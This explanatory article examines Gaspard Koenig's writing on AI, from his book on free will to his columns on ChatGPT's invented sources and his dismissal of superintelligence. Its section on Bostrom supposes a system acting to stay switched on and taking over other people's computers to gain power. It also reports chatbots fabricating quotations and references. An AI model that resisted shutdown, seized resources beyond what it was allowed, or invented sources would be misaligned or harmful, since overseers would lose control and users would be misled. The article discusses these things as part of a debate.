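# Gaspard Koenig's newspaper columns on generative AI and ChatGPT

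## Koenig's 2019 argument about free will and the columns that followed

Gaspard Koenig (born 1982) is a French philosopher, essayist and novelist in the classical liberal tradition, which bases politics on individual freedom and responsibility. He published a book on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2019, *La fin de l'individu* ("The End of the Individual"), and returned to the subject in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, in his column in the French business daily *Les Echos*. His later columns deal with generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images or sound from patterns learned in large collections of examples. In them, as in the book, he dismisses superintelligence (a hypothetical AI that far exceeds humans in almost every intellectual task) and calls for property rights in personal data.

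Koenig holds the *agrégation* in philosophy, a competitive French teaching qualification. In 2013 he founded GenerationLibre, a liberal think tank. He tried to run in the 2022 presidential election but fell short of the 500 endorsements required, as the philosopher André Comte-Sponville recounts in the foreword to Koenig's *Nature et liberté en 2050* (2026). His novel *Humus* (2023), about two young agronomists who want to save the earthworm, won the Interallié and Giono prizes. *Aqua* followed in 2026. In *Le souci écologique et le monde agricole dans Humus de Gaspard Koenig*, Zdrada-Cok (2025) describes his writing, across fiction, essays and politics, as a tool for conveying ideas. He wrote about autonomy well before he wrote about AI; the list of earlier works in *Humus* includes a 2015 essay subtitled *Combat pour l'autonomie*.

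### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a generative AI trained to continue text. Given the words "The cat is playing with a", such a model computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary (strictly, every word fragment). The probability is high for "ball", lower for "mouse" and close to zero for "parliament". The program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. This is why the same question can get different answers, as the computer scientist François Fleuret told the magazine Nota (2023).

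The odds depend on parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the program. In Fleuret's account, engineers start from random values and change them little by little until the program works, so they do not know how it produces its results. Koenig has this "black box" in mind when he writes about ChatGPT. OpenAI also tuned the system towards answers that human raters found satisfactory. An opinion article in the Swiss daily Le Temps (2023) concluded that the model often writes true sentences, but only as a side effect of statistical imitation, which matters for Koenig's later argument. Today's models can also write out long intermediate reasoning and look things up before they answer, though they still generally build their text piece by piece.

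ChatGPT did not exist when Koenig researched his book. The AI that worried him in 2019 was mostly software that ranks and recommends films, purchases, routes and partners.

### The argument of *La fin de l'individu*

The book opens with Koenig asking for a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher known for his warnings about superintelligence, who replied only, "Sorry, I can't help you." In the introduction to the German edition, *Das Ende des Individuums*, Koenig counts 125 specialists he did meet, including researchers, entrepreneurs, investors, lawmakers and artists. He travelled west around the world to meet them, from Cambridge and Oxford through five American cities to Shanghai and Beijing, then home via Tel Aviv and Copenhagen.

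He had a personal reason for going. As a liberal, he defends individual autonomy, a person's ability to form their own judgments and act on them. He believes Western institutions have rested on it since the Enlightenment. Individual rights, markets, elections and criminal courts all presuppose that people make their own choices and are responsible for them.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari had argued in the bestseller *Homo Deus* that this foundation is giving way. As Koenig reconstructs the argument, scientists already explain human choices in ways that leave little room for free will, and AI puts this theory into practice in daily life. If an algorithm knows people better than they know themselves and proposes more rational decisions than they would have reached alone, they will come to rely on it. The more they do so, the less their actions are their own. It then becomes hard to explain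 why they need a vote, or why a court should hold them responsible for a crime. Harari doubts that democracy, the free market and human rights can survive this.

Koenig takes the threat seriously but resists the conclusion. He complains that his fellow liberals ignore the risk because centuries of fighting the enemies of technology have left them too enthusiastic about progress. They usually consider an act free if nobody forced it. Koenig suggests that this test may be too weak, because some voluntary acts may not be free. If he is right, it is hard to use the standard defence of the market, that the customer is always right, when an algorithm has produced the customer's motives. He compares the moment to the crash of 1929, after which liberals had to give up pure laissez-faire and accept some state regulation.

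Koenig sees the danger in small, comfortable acts of delegation, which he compares to passing through turnstiles. Enjalbert (2019), reviewing the book for *Philosophie magazine*, explains that people pass one gate after another without being coerced, each time leaving a choice to the machine because doing so is easy and efficient, until they have given up control over work, justice, love and even morals. The announcement of Koenig's January 2020 talk in Paris, SKEMA Business School's *Conference of Gaspard Koenig* (2020), similarly warned that AI will erode the capacity for critical judgement, and said that people who blindly follow a film recommendation or a map show that the erosion has begun. Conversations with 125 experts can make the claim that it has begun plausible, but testing it would require measuring how users judge with and without the software.

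Koenig's solution is a form of compatibilism, the view that a choice can have causes and still be free. Following the American philosopher Daniel Dennett, he reverses the French term for free will, *libre arbitre*, to get *arbitre libre*, roughly "free arbitration". In his view, people cannot escape every influence, but they can know what influences them and decide in advance where to allow it. Enjalbert gives two of Koenig's examples: leaving the algorithm's optimised route, and choosing for oneself the list of books on which a shop bases its suggestions. This requires legal ownership of one's data, the technical means to move it elsewhere, and enough time, money and skill to keep making such choices. The personal requirements are demanding, and people with little spare time or money will have less of this freedom.

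Harari offers a difficult counterexample to Koenig's argument. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors, he explains that AI would have revealed his homosexuality to him earlier and spared him much torment. In this example, the algorithm is right and helps the person it advises. The reviewer replies, in Koenig's spirit, that such algorithms remove chance and that people need a right to wander and to dissent. That right has real value, but in Harari's case preserving it would have meant years of unhappiness.

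### The driver and the ladder

Koenig keeps returning to navigation software. He complains that people no longer look at a map, and also that the route on the screen is the one that improves traffic as a whole, which is not necessarily the best one for the driver. He explained this second point most fully to the sociologist Ivan Napreenko in *ChatGPT — the Antonym of Wikipedia* (2023), an interview for the technology news site ForkLog.

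Koenig gives no figures, but an example with invented ones shows how this could happen. A hundred drivers want to cross a town. The main road takes one minute for every five cars on it, and a side road takes 22 minutes however many cars use it. If the drivers choose for themselves, they all take the main road and need 20 minutes. Now an app sends 45 of them down the side road. The 55 who stay on the main road need only 11 minutes, and the average falls from 20 minutes to just under 16, but the 45 on the side road take two minutes longer than before. Any one of them could have saved more than ten minutes by ignoring the app and taking the main road.

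The ladder example has the same structure as the one about cars. Five people stand on the fifth rung of a ladder with ten rungs. Four of them can climb to the seventh rung if one drops to the third. This would raise the average height from 5 to 6.2, so it is a good decision if only the average matters. Koenig calls this logic utilitarian, after the moral theory that judges an action by the total well-being it produces, and he thinks AI systems routinely apply it. He objects on behalf of the person who drops, whose loss doesn't show in the total.

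A difference between the two cases weakens the comparison. A driver whom the app diverts today may be spared tomorrow, and if the app spreads the diversions fairly, everyone's journeys get shorter over a year. A selfish driver could sensibly agree to that, but the person on the third rung stays there. Koenig also offers Napreenko no evidence that any navigation company trades one driver's time against the others', and an app that simply showed each driver the quickest road would not do so. Drivers would still have handed over the decision, so his worry about judgement would stand, but the charge of utilitarianism would fail.

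The charge does not fit recommendations for films or purchases very well either. Koenig told Napreenko about a projector he had bought to watch films from his computer. It worked only with Netflix, Google Play and YouTube, and it made him sign in to a Google account, after which he received a flood of suggestions. A company was steering him for its own commercial reasons, not sacrificing him for the average. That is a more familiar complaint and calls for different remedies.

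### Why he thinks AI suits China

If AI favours the whole over the individual, it should fit best in societies that already consider this right. Koenig agrees with the American investor Peter Thiel that AI is "communist", in the sense that it centralises and standardises. In a Confucian society, he argues, virtue means fitting into the community, so a route that delays one driver by a few minutes for everyone's sake is morally admirable. Western thought goes back to Socrates, who taught people to think for themselves and defied authority, whereas Confucius served as an official and advised his ruler on harmony. In Koenig's telling, engineers at Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, are doing something perfectly normal when they share data with the police, while Westerners would see a breach of privacy.

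The history is less neat than Koenig presents it. He treats Confucius and Socrates as contemporaries, but Confucius died around 479 BC, roughly a decade before Socrates was born. The *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, advise opposing a ruler openly rather than deceiving him, and Socrates accepted an Athenian court's death sentence when he could have fled. Koenig's fieldwork in China was also thin, with two cities on his itinerary. When Napreenko asked whether he regretted not interviewing more Chinese people, Koenig spoke of how easily their confidence charms a visitor, and of Europeans in China who had come to accept facial recognition in schools.

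Koenig thinks a traveller today should go to China as Alexis de Tocqueville went to the United States in the 1830s to see what democracy would become. The traveller would see a society governed by AI and be able to say why Europe should not follow. In the book, he also criticises Europe. *Gaspard Kœnig, La fin de l'individu*, a review by the University of Trier's institute for law and digitalisation (IRDT), summarises the geopolitical chapter: China embraces the technology regardless of the harm to freedom, Europe loves freedom and is suicidally hostile to technology, and the United States takes a middle path.

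### A criticism from Trier

The same reviewer calls the book the most stimulating they have read on its subject, but suggests that Koenig's criticism of AI may really be a criticism of utilitarianism. The reviewer grants that many AI applications have utilitarian aims, but argues that the two are not necessarily linked. A dictator can also use AI, and so, the reviewer hopes, can a free person.

The objection is a good one, because the ladder example involves no software. Five people who favour averages could reach the same decision by a show of hands. If the fault lies in what the system maximises, the solution is to change that aim, and much of the book's alarm about AI as such loses its basis. By 2023 Koenig had moved much closer to this view, or had perhaps held it all along. He told Napreenko that technology is neutral, that its use depends on the society around it, and that the threat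 does not lie in AI itself. This is hard to reconcile with his agreement with Thiel. The objection does not answer his point about the turnstile, because people who stop making decisions lose practice at it, whatever aim the software serves.

Le Quotidien du Médecin had smaller reservations. It found Koenig slightly irritating and closer to a French essayist than to a philosopher, but envied his contacts.

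### The record after the book

The list of Koenig's traceable texts and appearances on AI is short. It includes one earlier *Les Echos* piece because he refers back to it in 2023.

| Date | Text or appearance | Where | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2018 | "Chaque citoyen doit pouvoir vendre ses données personnelles" | *Les Echos* | Selling one's personal data |
| 2019 | *La fin de l'individu* | Éditions de l'Observatoire | AI and free will |
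| 29 January 2020 | Talk to students | SKEMA Business School, Paris | AI and critical judgement |
| Between ChatGPT's release and early April 2023 | "La faillite épistémologique de ChatGPT" | *Les Echos* | ChatGPT and the loss of sources |
| April 2023 | Column, original title unknown | *Les Echos* | Superintelligence, data, truth |
| 9 October 2023 | Interview with Ivan Napreenko | ForkLog | The book, China, ChatGPT |

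The April column circulates as a newsletter's repost without title or date, but its contents date it roughly. Koenig treats two events of late March 2023 as fresh news, the open letter asking for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 and the Italian data protection authority's decision to block ChatGPT. He also links to "La faillite épistémologique de ChatGPT" ("The epistemological failure of ChatGPT") as an earlier column of his in the same newspaper.

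Koenig's latest known comments on AI are in the ForkLog interview, published shortly after the Russian edition of the book came out. He may have written more, but his documented work from 2024 to 2026 concerns ecology. In a talk given in November 2024 and published in 2026, he said he had promoted classical liberalism for about ten years before turning to ecology, which he had until then followed only casually and now considers the major subject of the age. A January 2026 interview in *L'Express*, Le Fol's *Il n'y a plus d'eau pure, nulle part*, is about *Aqua*. It is unclear whether he still writes for *Les Echos*. Comte-Sponville's introduction to the 2024 talk mentions the think tank, the campaign and the books but no newspaper column, which is only weak evidence that he had stopped.

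In his April 2023 column, Koenig discusses three fears in increasing order of how seriously he takes them. He thinks the signatories of the pause letter exaggerate the risk that a superintelligence could destroy life on earth. He finds the Italian authority's objection to ChatGPT's use of personal data too modest, since most online platforms do the same. For him, the real issue is what generative AI does to people's relation to truth.

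## His case against ChatGPT as a source of knowledge

By April 2023 Koenig had already written a column, "La faillite épistémologique de ChatGPT", about what he called "the tragic disappearance of sources". His April column develops that complaint at greater length. Nobody can trace the path from a model's training texts to a particular answer. When a user asks for sources, the program supplies probable ones, which may have nothing to do with how it produced the answer. Koenig concludes that nobody can demonstrate, refute or explain the result. He accepts that well-informed readers will sort good answers from bad, but ChatGPT had 100 million active users by then, and he doubts that many of them wonder where its statements come from. He fears that if enough people absorb unchecked text, they will no longer have any knowledge in common.

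The first half of this argument is about software and the second half about people, so they need different kinds of evidence.

### Probable sources and exact ones

Koenig grants that ChatGPT and Microsoft's search engine Bing can cite sources on request. But he objects that they give the user *des sources* (some probable sources) rather than *les sources* (the exact ones).

A language model that works without a search engine writes a reference as it writes any other text, by choosing words that are likely to follow the ones before them. In a passage about nature in eighteenth-century philosophy, "Rousseau" is a likely name, *Emile* a likely title and "Book IV" a likely place. The model doesn't check the reference against the book, so the reference can be false. AI researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

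A chatbot with web search fetches pages, adds their text to the user's question and generates an answer from both. The pages usually exist, and a reader can open them. The model also draws on its training, so Koenig is right that a link at the end of a sentence does not prove that the sentence came from that page. But he treats Bing and ChatGPT alike, although a reader who can open a real page is far better off than one given an invented title.

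Koenig credits Laurence Devillers, a professor of artificial intelligence at Sorbonne University, with drawing attention to the problem. He then says that the "black box" of machine learning prevents anyone from retracing the program's steps, but he doesn't quote her, and it is unclear whether this point is also hers. Her conclusions were calmer than those of Koenig, who calls the technology a "cognitive nuclear bomb". In *Pourquoi le site Internet ChatGPT facilite-t-il la triche des élèves ?*, an article about pupils who cheat with ChatGPT, she warned that it could produce misleading content as easily as accurate content and might spread fake news. She opposed a ban and wanted people of all ages to learn what such tools can and cannot do.

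### What he takes from Kissinger

The philosophical part of Koenig's argument draws most on *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal essay by Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Daniel Huttenlocher, a dean at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They argue that Enlightenment scientists built up knowledge in steps that others could test and teach, whereas a language model distils billions of items into an answer whose precise sources and reasons remain unknown. Koenig borrows the phrase "cumulative ambiguities" from their sentence "Enlightenment science accumulated certainties; the new AI generates cumulative ambiguities."

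In the essay, Kissinger and his co-authors also suggest how the ambiguities might accumulate, which Koenig does not discuss. If people learn from AI's changing output as well as from human writing, they expect this may distort what now counts as ordinary human knowledge.

Koenig leaves out the hopeful half of the three men's argument. They thought that AI combined with human reason would be a more powerful means of discovery than human reason alone, and that breakthroughs on traditional scientific problems had become probable. Their fear was that AI would increase knowledge without increasing understanding. Koenig turns this into a claim about truth, which requires a further argument, because an answer that nobody fully understands can still be true, and people can have good reasons to believe it.

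### His two tests

For the column, Koenig asked ChatGPT, "Qui est Gaspard Koenig ?" ("Who is Gaspard Koenig?"). He found the answer not entirely false but "constantly approximate", and considered it so dangerous because it was impossible to denounce. He quotes none of it, so his readers cannot judge how bad the errors were. The omission is awkward because he is complaining about text that readers cannot check. He may have meant errors such as calling him a libertarian economist (an invented example), which would be close enough to the truth for readers to accept but would still mislead them.

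Six months later, Koenig described a better test to Napreenko. He was working on a book about philosophers and the earth, and wanted something a philosopher had written about compost. Neither his friends nor Google could help. ChatGPT immediately gave him a quotation that suited his purpose, which it attributed to the fourth book of Rousseau's *Emile*. He read the whole volume to check and found nothing like it. When he reported this, ChatGPT answered "Pardon". Koenig pointed out that the program had not looked at the original, and said "Pardon" was just the most likely word to follow a message reporting a mistake. If he is right, the apology carried no information, since ChatGPT might also have apologised for a genuine quotation if he had said it was missing.

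Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher had a similar experience when they asked for six references on Kissinger's thoughts on technology. They received one real title with the wrong date and five convincing fabrications. All these testers were unusually well placed to catch the errors, since two of the questions were about the testers themselves and Koenig was willing to read a volume of Rousseau to check. Their anecdotes prove that early versions of ChatGPT invented sources, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happened.

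### The "anti-Wikipedia"

After the Rousseau story, Koenig called ChatGPT "the anti-Wikipedia". He told Napreenko that Wikipedia's contributors link obsessively to their sources, while ChatGPT offers knowledge without any. He predicted that nobody would be able to tell illusions from truths, and blamed elites who promote the technology because they fear missing out on profits.

Vermeirsche and Sanjuan's *L'IA générative, un nouveau Wikipédia ?* draws the same contrast in more detail. Wikipedia's readers can follow the footnotes, open the history of every edit and read the page where contributors argued about it. A chatbot's answer has no such history. In August 2025 the researchers asked five online chatbots, and three models that ran on their own computer, to write French Wikipedia entries on Laurent Casanova, a Communist politician and member of the Resistance, and on the "shield and sword"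 thesis, the discredited idea that Marshal Pétain only pretended to collaborate with Nazi Germany, as a shield that complemented de Gaulle's sword.

ChatGPT recognised the thesis but invented references and mentioned a "General Paul Touvier", who was never a general. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave real references with mistakes and described a video documentary as a book. Mistral-small, one of the models without web access, attributed the thesis to a seventh-century Irish monk. Perplexity, a chatbot built around a search engine, did best on both subjects and had the most reliable references. Wikipedia's entry on the thesis was clearly better than anything the programs wrote.

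The results also complicate Koenig's contrast. Perplexity took most of its text on the thesis from Wikipedia, so the best of the chatbots was largely passing on the work of Wikipedia's volunteers. Vermeirsche and Sanjuan suppose that it would pass on their errors just as readily. For several years, when few people read or watched the page, Wikipedia's entry presented an ambiguous version of the discredited thesis. Contributors eventually corrected it, and anyone can see how. A mistake on Wikipedia is in one public place, so one person can correct it for everyone, whereas Koenig's complaint about Rousseau got him an apology and, as far as he knew, helped no one else.

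People were just as worried when Wikipedia appeared, according to Laure Soulier, a computer scientist quoted at length in Sorbonne Université's *ChatGPT*. But she added that a search engine gives users access to sources and lets them take an active part in building their knowledge, which a direct answer may not do.

### Are the answers undemonstrable, irrefutable and inexplicable?

Koenig's three adjectives are separate claims, and only the last holds up well.

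Koenig refuted the Rousseau quotation himself by reading the book, yet immediately afterwards he told Napreenko that nobody can verify or refute what ChatGPT produces. He would have been right to make the weaker claim that refuting a statement can take far more effort than generating it. ChatGPT produced the quotation in seconds, and Koenig had to read a volume to establish that it was not there. The effort depends on the case, though. Because a quotation consists of exact words, a text search in an electronic copy of *Emile* would have settled the matter in minutes. Vague answers, like the one about his life, are harder to refute, but the same is true of vague writing by people.

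Mathematics provides the clearest counterexample to the "not demonstrable" claim. A language model can write a proof as code for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematicians still have to check that the code states the theorem they care about, but then they can trust the result without knowing how the model found it. The old method of testing each step still works here, with a machine doing the testing, although Kissinger and his co-authors had expected that people would need "entirely different methods" to justify what generative AI produces.

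Few subjects allow proof of that kind. No program can verify a claim about Rousseau or Laurent Casanova from fixed rules. People need documents to check such claims, so the missing sources matter more in history and politics than in mathematics.

Of Koenig's objections, "not explicable" is the best supported. Engineers can inspect every parameter of a language model, but they generally cannot tell which training texts led to a given sentence. The reasoning that current models write out before answering does not solve this problem, because the model generates that text too, and it may not reflect what determined the answer.

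It is less clear how much this gap matters to a reader. Koenig does not distinguish the texts that caused an answer from the texts that would justify it. A historian who has forgotten where they first read a date can still find and cite a document that lets others check it. A "probable" source that exists and supports the claim serves the same purpose, even if it played no part in producing the answer. Gras and Varoquaux take a similar approach in *Knowing with Large Language Models*, focusing less on whether a model's text counts as knowledge than on what people can come to know through it.

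Authors still need the exact path if they want credit for their work, and readers need it if they want to know whether five answers that agree all rest on the same bad page.

### How often the answers are wrong

If readers can check an answer but seldom do, how often it is wrong matters a great deal. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union tested AI assistants on the news, and they misrepresented it in 45% of cases, according to the data site Voronoi. This figure does not measure how often a linked page failed to support the sentence next to it, which would be the most direct test of Koenig's point about probable sources.

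Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures how often models guess. Its test has 3,000 factual questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which also include partial answers and refusals.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The rate applies only to the other 40. Leaving partial answers aside, a rate of 59% means about 24 false answers and 16 refusals, so more than a quarter of the 84 answers the user receives are false. At a rate of 4%, the model gives about 2 false answers and 38 refusals, and only about one answer in thirty is false.

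The leading models of late 2026 span this whole range. The October figures come from the evaluation page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Month in 2026 | Rate | False answers if 40 of 100 questions are not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
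| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% | about 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% | 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | November | 55% | 22 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% | about 24 |

The last column is only an illustration, because the models differ in how many questions they get right. GPT-6.2 Astra came second for correct answers, so a model can answer many questions correctly and still guess often. The questions are also harder than most of what people ask, since Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy. They test recall, so the rates do not apply directly to a chatbot that can search the web.

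Koenig wrote as if making things up were built into the technology. The two Google models' results suggest that developers can greatly reduce it, at least in tests like this one. Kissinger and his co-authors had called for something similar in 2023, writing that ChatGPT must be able to convey what it does not know. A refusal warns the user, but a user who receives a correct answer still cannot see where it came from.

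### From unchecked answers to lost common knowledge

Koenig's evidence for the second half of his argument is thin. He cites ChatGPT's 100 million users, the way conspiracy theories flourish on social networks, and the realistic pictures people make with the image generator Midjourney. He gives no figures on how many users check what they read.

Still, there are reasons to think that many do not. Kissinger and his co-authors point to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's output too much, and expect it to be especially strong when the text sounds authoritative. Some errors also give a reader no cause for suspicion. In Vermeirsche and Sanjuan's test, ChatGPT falsely wrote that Laurent Casanova had been deported to the Mauthausen concentration camp, which a reader might expect in the life of a Communist in the Resistance.

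Koenig goes much further when he predicts the "disintegration of the idea of truth". People who believe a false story about Casanova still have the idea of truth; they are mistaken about a fact. His other claim, that universal connection may end up destroying the possibility of shared knowledge, is easier to defend. One argument for it, which he does not make, is that two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers, and neither sees the other's. Everyone who opens a Wikipedia entry on the same day, by contrast, sees the same page, even if it is wrong. Chatbot users may therefore disagree without ever finding out that they started from different texts.

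### From who chooses to what people can check

In his 2019 book, Koenig worried about whether the person or the software chooses. In 2023 he worried about whether people can check what they believe before they choose. He does not explicitly connect the two concerns. He told Napreenko that "free will, independence, autonomy" allow him to decide instead of the machine. Later in the interview he said that the spread of unchecked knowledge was a real problem posed by AI, unlike malevolent superintelligence or mass unemployment. In the April column he mentions neither free will nor autonomy. The closest link between the two concerns is the Enlightenment, to which he traces both the autonomous individual and the conception of knowledge that he thinks generative AI departs from.

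The rest is inference, though it fits his 2019 view that free people know what influences them. A driver who follows a navigation app knows that software picked the route and can ignore it, but someone who has come to believe an invented quotation may not know there is anything to ignore. They still make their own choice, but they base it on a belief whose origin they cannot see.

A liberal could reply that people have always acted on bad information from newspapers and neighbours without losing their free will. That reply is strong as long as people can find out that the information was bad. Koenig could, because he had the volume, the time to read it and enough training to notice what was missing. Checking a chatbot's sources puts as much of a burden on the individual as his 2019 remedy for recommendation software did.

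## Why he doubts that machines think, and what he says of work and art

Koenig takes ChatGPT's invented quotations far more seriously than the prospect of a machine smarter than people. In the April 2023 column, he calls superintelligence an old science-fiction fantasy and gives it only a few short paragraphs. He draws on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's idea that only a living body can want anything. In the October interview, he adds that machines merely recombine human work, and explains why he doesn't expect mass unemployment.

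### The argument from the living body

Damasio's work centres on homeostasis, the processes by which a living body keeps itself within the limits it needs to survive. When blood sugar falls, a person feels hungry, and food becomes worth looking for. On this view, things matter to people because they help keep the body alive or endanger it.

Koenig argues that people can give meaning to things and make decisions because they are flesh and blood. Software has no body to keep alive, so in his view it has no goals of its own. A superintelligence without goals could not "want" good or evil.

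The best evidence for the human half of this argument comes from Damasio's patients. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described a man he called Elliot, who had lost part of his frontal lobes because of a brain tumour. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests but felt very little emotion, and he could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort a pile of papers. He could list the options, but none of them felt better than the others. Damasio concluded that bodily feeling is part of how people decide. If he is right, a mind that only reasoned would be bad at running a life.

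The neuropsychologist Mark Solms holds a related view. According to Maize's *Preparing for the overtake*, he believes that consciousness arises in deep parts of the brain that people share with many other animals, not in its most developed regions. If he is right, a computer is less likely to start feeling things just because it gets better at reasoning.

Elliot's case shows what happens to a human brain that loses its feelings, but it doesn't show that everything that makes choices needs feelings. A chess program picks a good move in a second without any. Damasio has also been more open to feeling machines than Koenig's column suggests. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), which he wrote with Kingson Man, proposes robots made of soft, vulnerable materials that would have to regulate their own condition and might therefore come to care about what they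 do. At most, Damasio's work supports the claim that a machine without such a body has no ends of its own.

### Harm without desire

Koenig writes that the signatories of the pause letter mainly fear an AI "dotée d'une forme de conscience" (endowed with a form of consciousness), which would let it break free of its creators. But the argument he is trying to refute does not depend on AI being conscious.

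Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at finding means to an end. Koenig objects that this reduces intelligence to a capacity for calculation. The definition is narrower than what most people mean by the word, but a system very good at finding means to an end could do a great deal of damage whether or not it deserves to be called intelligent.

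Bostrom adds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For example, a system that designs medicines and one that books train tickets would both do better with more computing power, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Either might therefore act to stay switched on without valuing its own existence, because it has to be running to design the medicine or book the ticket.

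Koenig's argument therefore has a gap in its last step. Even if a machine cannot want evil, it could still do great harm, because people can supply the goal and the machine can reach it by means they would never have approved. If the ticket-booking system took over other people's computers to get more power, for example, it would harm the owners whether or not it wanted anything.

In *IA, quo vadis ?*, Andler and Khamassi (2025) distinguish "synthetic" from "substitute" intelligence. Synthetic intelligence would be the same thing as human intelligence, produced by other means. Substitute intelligence merely gets the tasks done, and may outdo people at some of them, as it does at chess and Go. They agree with Koenig that a fully general intelligence would need some capacity to set its own goals. They describe how AI researchers set aside consciousness, understanding and emotion early on because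 the task was so vast. Koenig has a good case that today's software is not synthetic intelligence, but a very powerful substitute would be enough for Bostrom's argument.

In his book *La fin de l'individu*, Koenig thinks recommendation software could undermine the foundations of liberal democracy, even though it has no will. He therefore cannot dismiss a different large-scale harm by saying that machines have no will.

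Koenig could have raised other objections to Bostrom. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and does not show that anyone will build a dangerous system. It is also unclear whether a language model, trained first to continue text and then to satisfy human raters, has a final goal.

### Astrophysicists and dualists

Koenig describes Bostrom and the Swedish-American physicist Max Tegmark as astrophysicists with a taste for extreme scenarios. The label roughly fits Tegmark, who made his name in cosmology, but Bostrom is a philosopher, and his 2012 paper lists his affiliation as Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The mistake does not affect the argument about bodies, but it makes a disagreement between philosophers look like one between a philosopher and scientists straying outside their field.

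He also calls them "the new dualists" and "metaphysicians". Descartes held that mind and body are two different substances. Spinoza held that they are one thing seen in two ways, and Koenig credits Damasio with restoring Spinoza's reputation. Koenig thinks anyone who expects intelligence without flesh has gone back to Descartes and believes in the omnipotence of the mind. The American philosopher John Searle made a similar charge against AI researchers in 1980.

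But a program always runs on a physical machine, as Koenig knows. He complained to Napreenko that people talk about "the cloud" as if data lived in the heavens, when it is a matter of electricity. Unlike Descartes, people who think silicon could do the work of neurons believe that a mind needs something physical. The disagreement is over whether that physical thing must be alive. Damasio's patients are relevant to that question, but calling the other side dualists does not settle it.

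Koenig also dislikes it when people confuse machines with minds in everyday life. He detests the idea of children saying "please" to Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. He sees this as a kind of animism, the belief that objects have souls.

### Who signed the pause letter

In the interview, Koenig dismissed the letter partly because of who had signed it. He said the signatories were mostly astrophysicists, philosophers and sociologists, with relatively few AI experts. He added that such ideas often come from people who do not understand how the technology works.

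Koenig's own column names Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the world's best-known AI researchers, among the signatories of the open letter. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), Bengio, who founded that Quebec institute, was one of hundreds of key players in AI and technology who signed. The Decoder also lists Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, and three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind. Koenig had visited Russell's house in Berkeley while working on his own book. In that book, he calls the textbook Russell wrote with Peter Norvig the bible of computer science students and admits that he did not get through its introduction.

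Experts may well have been a small share of the thousands who signed, but Koenig cannot blame the fear on ignorance when researchers of this rank share it. The signatures don't show who is right, though, because other experts disagreed, including Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook's parent company, whom Koenig had also interviewed.

The letter is also closer to Koenig's own position than his readers would guess. The signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) first ask whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with "propaganda and untruth", and whether to automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. They then turn to nonhuman minds that might replace people. They also complain that not even the creators of the new systems can understand them, which is Koenig's complaint about the black box. He could have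 cited the signatories as allies on truth while rejecting their fears about superintelligence.

Koenig also overstates the open letter's request, describing it as a moratorium on the development of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limits the request to training models larger than GPT-4 and excludes other research and existing products.

### Does a machine only correlate human work?

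Koenig told Napreenko that a machine has no intelligence, strictly speaking, and imitates thinking by correlating the results of human labour. A child who sees a cat once will recognise cats for life, whereas a machine needs millions of pictures that people have already sorted.

The book explains why with the example of a cat. A programmer who defines a cat as having four paws must then define a paw, and must also account for a maimed cat, which a two-year-old would still recognise at once. Researchers therefore gave up on definitions and let the software find patterns in labelled pictures. For ImageNet, a database from the early 2010s, tens of thousands of people sorted millions of images into more than 20,000 categories. A computer scientist at IBM told Koenig that AI still forms no general concepts.

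He compares this hidden labour to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing automaton of 1769 with a human player concealed inside. He applies the same idea to an AI that, according to a 2018 headline, had beaten fifteen leading Chinese doctors at diagnosing brain tumours. Thousands of doctors had labelled the scans it learned from. Koenig asks what is so astonishing about ten thousand doctors together doing better than fifteen colleagues.

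This is a good correction to the headline, but the comparison with the child is less fair. A child who sees a cat for the first time has already spent months looking at the world, with a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years. Today's models can often recognise a new kind of object from one or two pictures because of what they learned before. They still need far more data overall than a child does, so Koenig is right that the two learn very differently.

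He goes further and concludes from that difference that AI reproduces the results of thought but not the process. He draws on LeCun, who told him that "neural networks" resemble the brain only as an aeroplane's wings resemble a bird's. But aeroplanes do fly, so if thinking is like flying, a machine could think by a method of its own. Koenig needs a reason why thinking is different, and the only one he offers is the living body.

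The example of the pooled doctors also implies a limit, since combining human answers should not produce an answer that no human had. Koenig's own book describes two ways around this limit. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, checked millions of combinations within seconds, so it could find a move that no person had suggested. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward when its results are good and learns from its mistakes. People still decide which results are good, but they do not have to supply the answer.

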